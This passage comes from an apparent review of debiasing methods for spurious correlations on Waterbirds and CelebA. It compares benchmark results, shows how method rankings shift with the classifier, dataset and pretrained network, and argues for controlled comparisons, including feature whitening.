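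The extra pictures combine birds from CUB with backgrounds from Places, the same two sources used to make Waterbirds. The phrase "no minority examples" is therefore accurate for the Waterbirds training set but generous for all the network's training data, since birds on random backgrounds are just what the missing groups would have supplied.

Zaazou and Thomas tested BAP on real photographs, where it improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original features on two pairs of similar birds. After a separate round of pretraining on vehicles, it gained 30 points at telling cars from trucks, although that round included no trucks. However, one of their side experiments suggests that good results on pasted images may not carry over to real photographs. When they replaced the averaged vectors with two arbitrary ones, one for each class, the network still reached 90.2% on a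 synthetic bird task but scored as low as 11.7% on real photographs.

The paper acknowledges that BAP also can't be applied to CelebA, because signs of gender are part of the face, not a background that can be swapped.

### Whether the datasets still separate methods

The top methods in the usual results tables barely differ. Zhao and colleagues list four recent methods, including their own, that score between 90.3% and 93.5% on Waterbirds and between 91.0% and 92.0% on CelebA, where the differences are well within sampling error. By 2022, ERM with a strong network and a refitted last layer had matched or passed all four.

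Waterbirds does separate methods that have less help, but their order depends on the choice of classifier, which has little to do with debiasing. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) corrects the outputs of pretrained models without retraining them. With a linear classifier, its new method scored 80.0%, compared with 64.8% and 60.9% for the rival methods PRISM and FairerCLIP. With classification by similarity to a class vector instead, FairerCLIP rose to 77.4% and overtook PRISM, which scored 67.9%.

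The ranking of methods also changes with the dataset, even for the same network. In results Wu and Cai list for CLIP ViT-L/14, a small add-on network trained with ERM beats a version of DFR on Waterbirds (78.4% to 65.9%) but loses to it on CelebA (36.7% to 83.7%). Changing the network can also change the ranking. In experiments by Yang, Nushi and colleagues, the version of their method that uses group labels beat group DRO by 3.8 points on CLIP's ResNet-50 but trailed it by 0.3 points on the larger transformer.

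A fair comparison would start every method from the same pretrained weights. Using the same architecture is not enough, as the five ViT-B networks in SubpopBench show. The comparison would also hold constant the image crop, the prompt or classification rule, any extra training images, and the group labels available for training and model selection. A table that compares methods that adjust the whole network with methods that leave it frozen should label each method accordingly.

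The scale of the features belongs on that list as well. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers on frozen features. With the usual L2 penalty, the cost of relying on the different directions in the features is

$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the features along direction $j$ and $v_j$ is the classifier's weight after rescaling that variance to 1. A direction with 25 times the variance costs a twenty-fifth as much, so a prominent background gets an advantage over a subtle bird. *Whitening* rescales all directions to equal variance and removes this advantage without group labels. It improved robustness on standard benchmarks and could also improve DFR, so two papers that use the same frozen network may still disagree if only one rescales its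 features.

Even with all this held fixed, a method should be tested on more than one pretrained network. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* adds tests on transformers pretrained on two versions of ImageNet to its main ResNet-50 results, which is an easy way to check whether a gain depends on the pretrained model. Each network also needs its own ERM and DFR scores. Refitting the last layer of a better network already gives 97.2%, so an improvement over a 2019 baseline is weak evidence that a new method helps.
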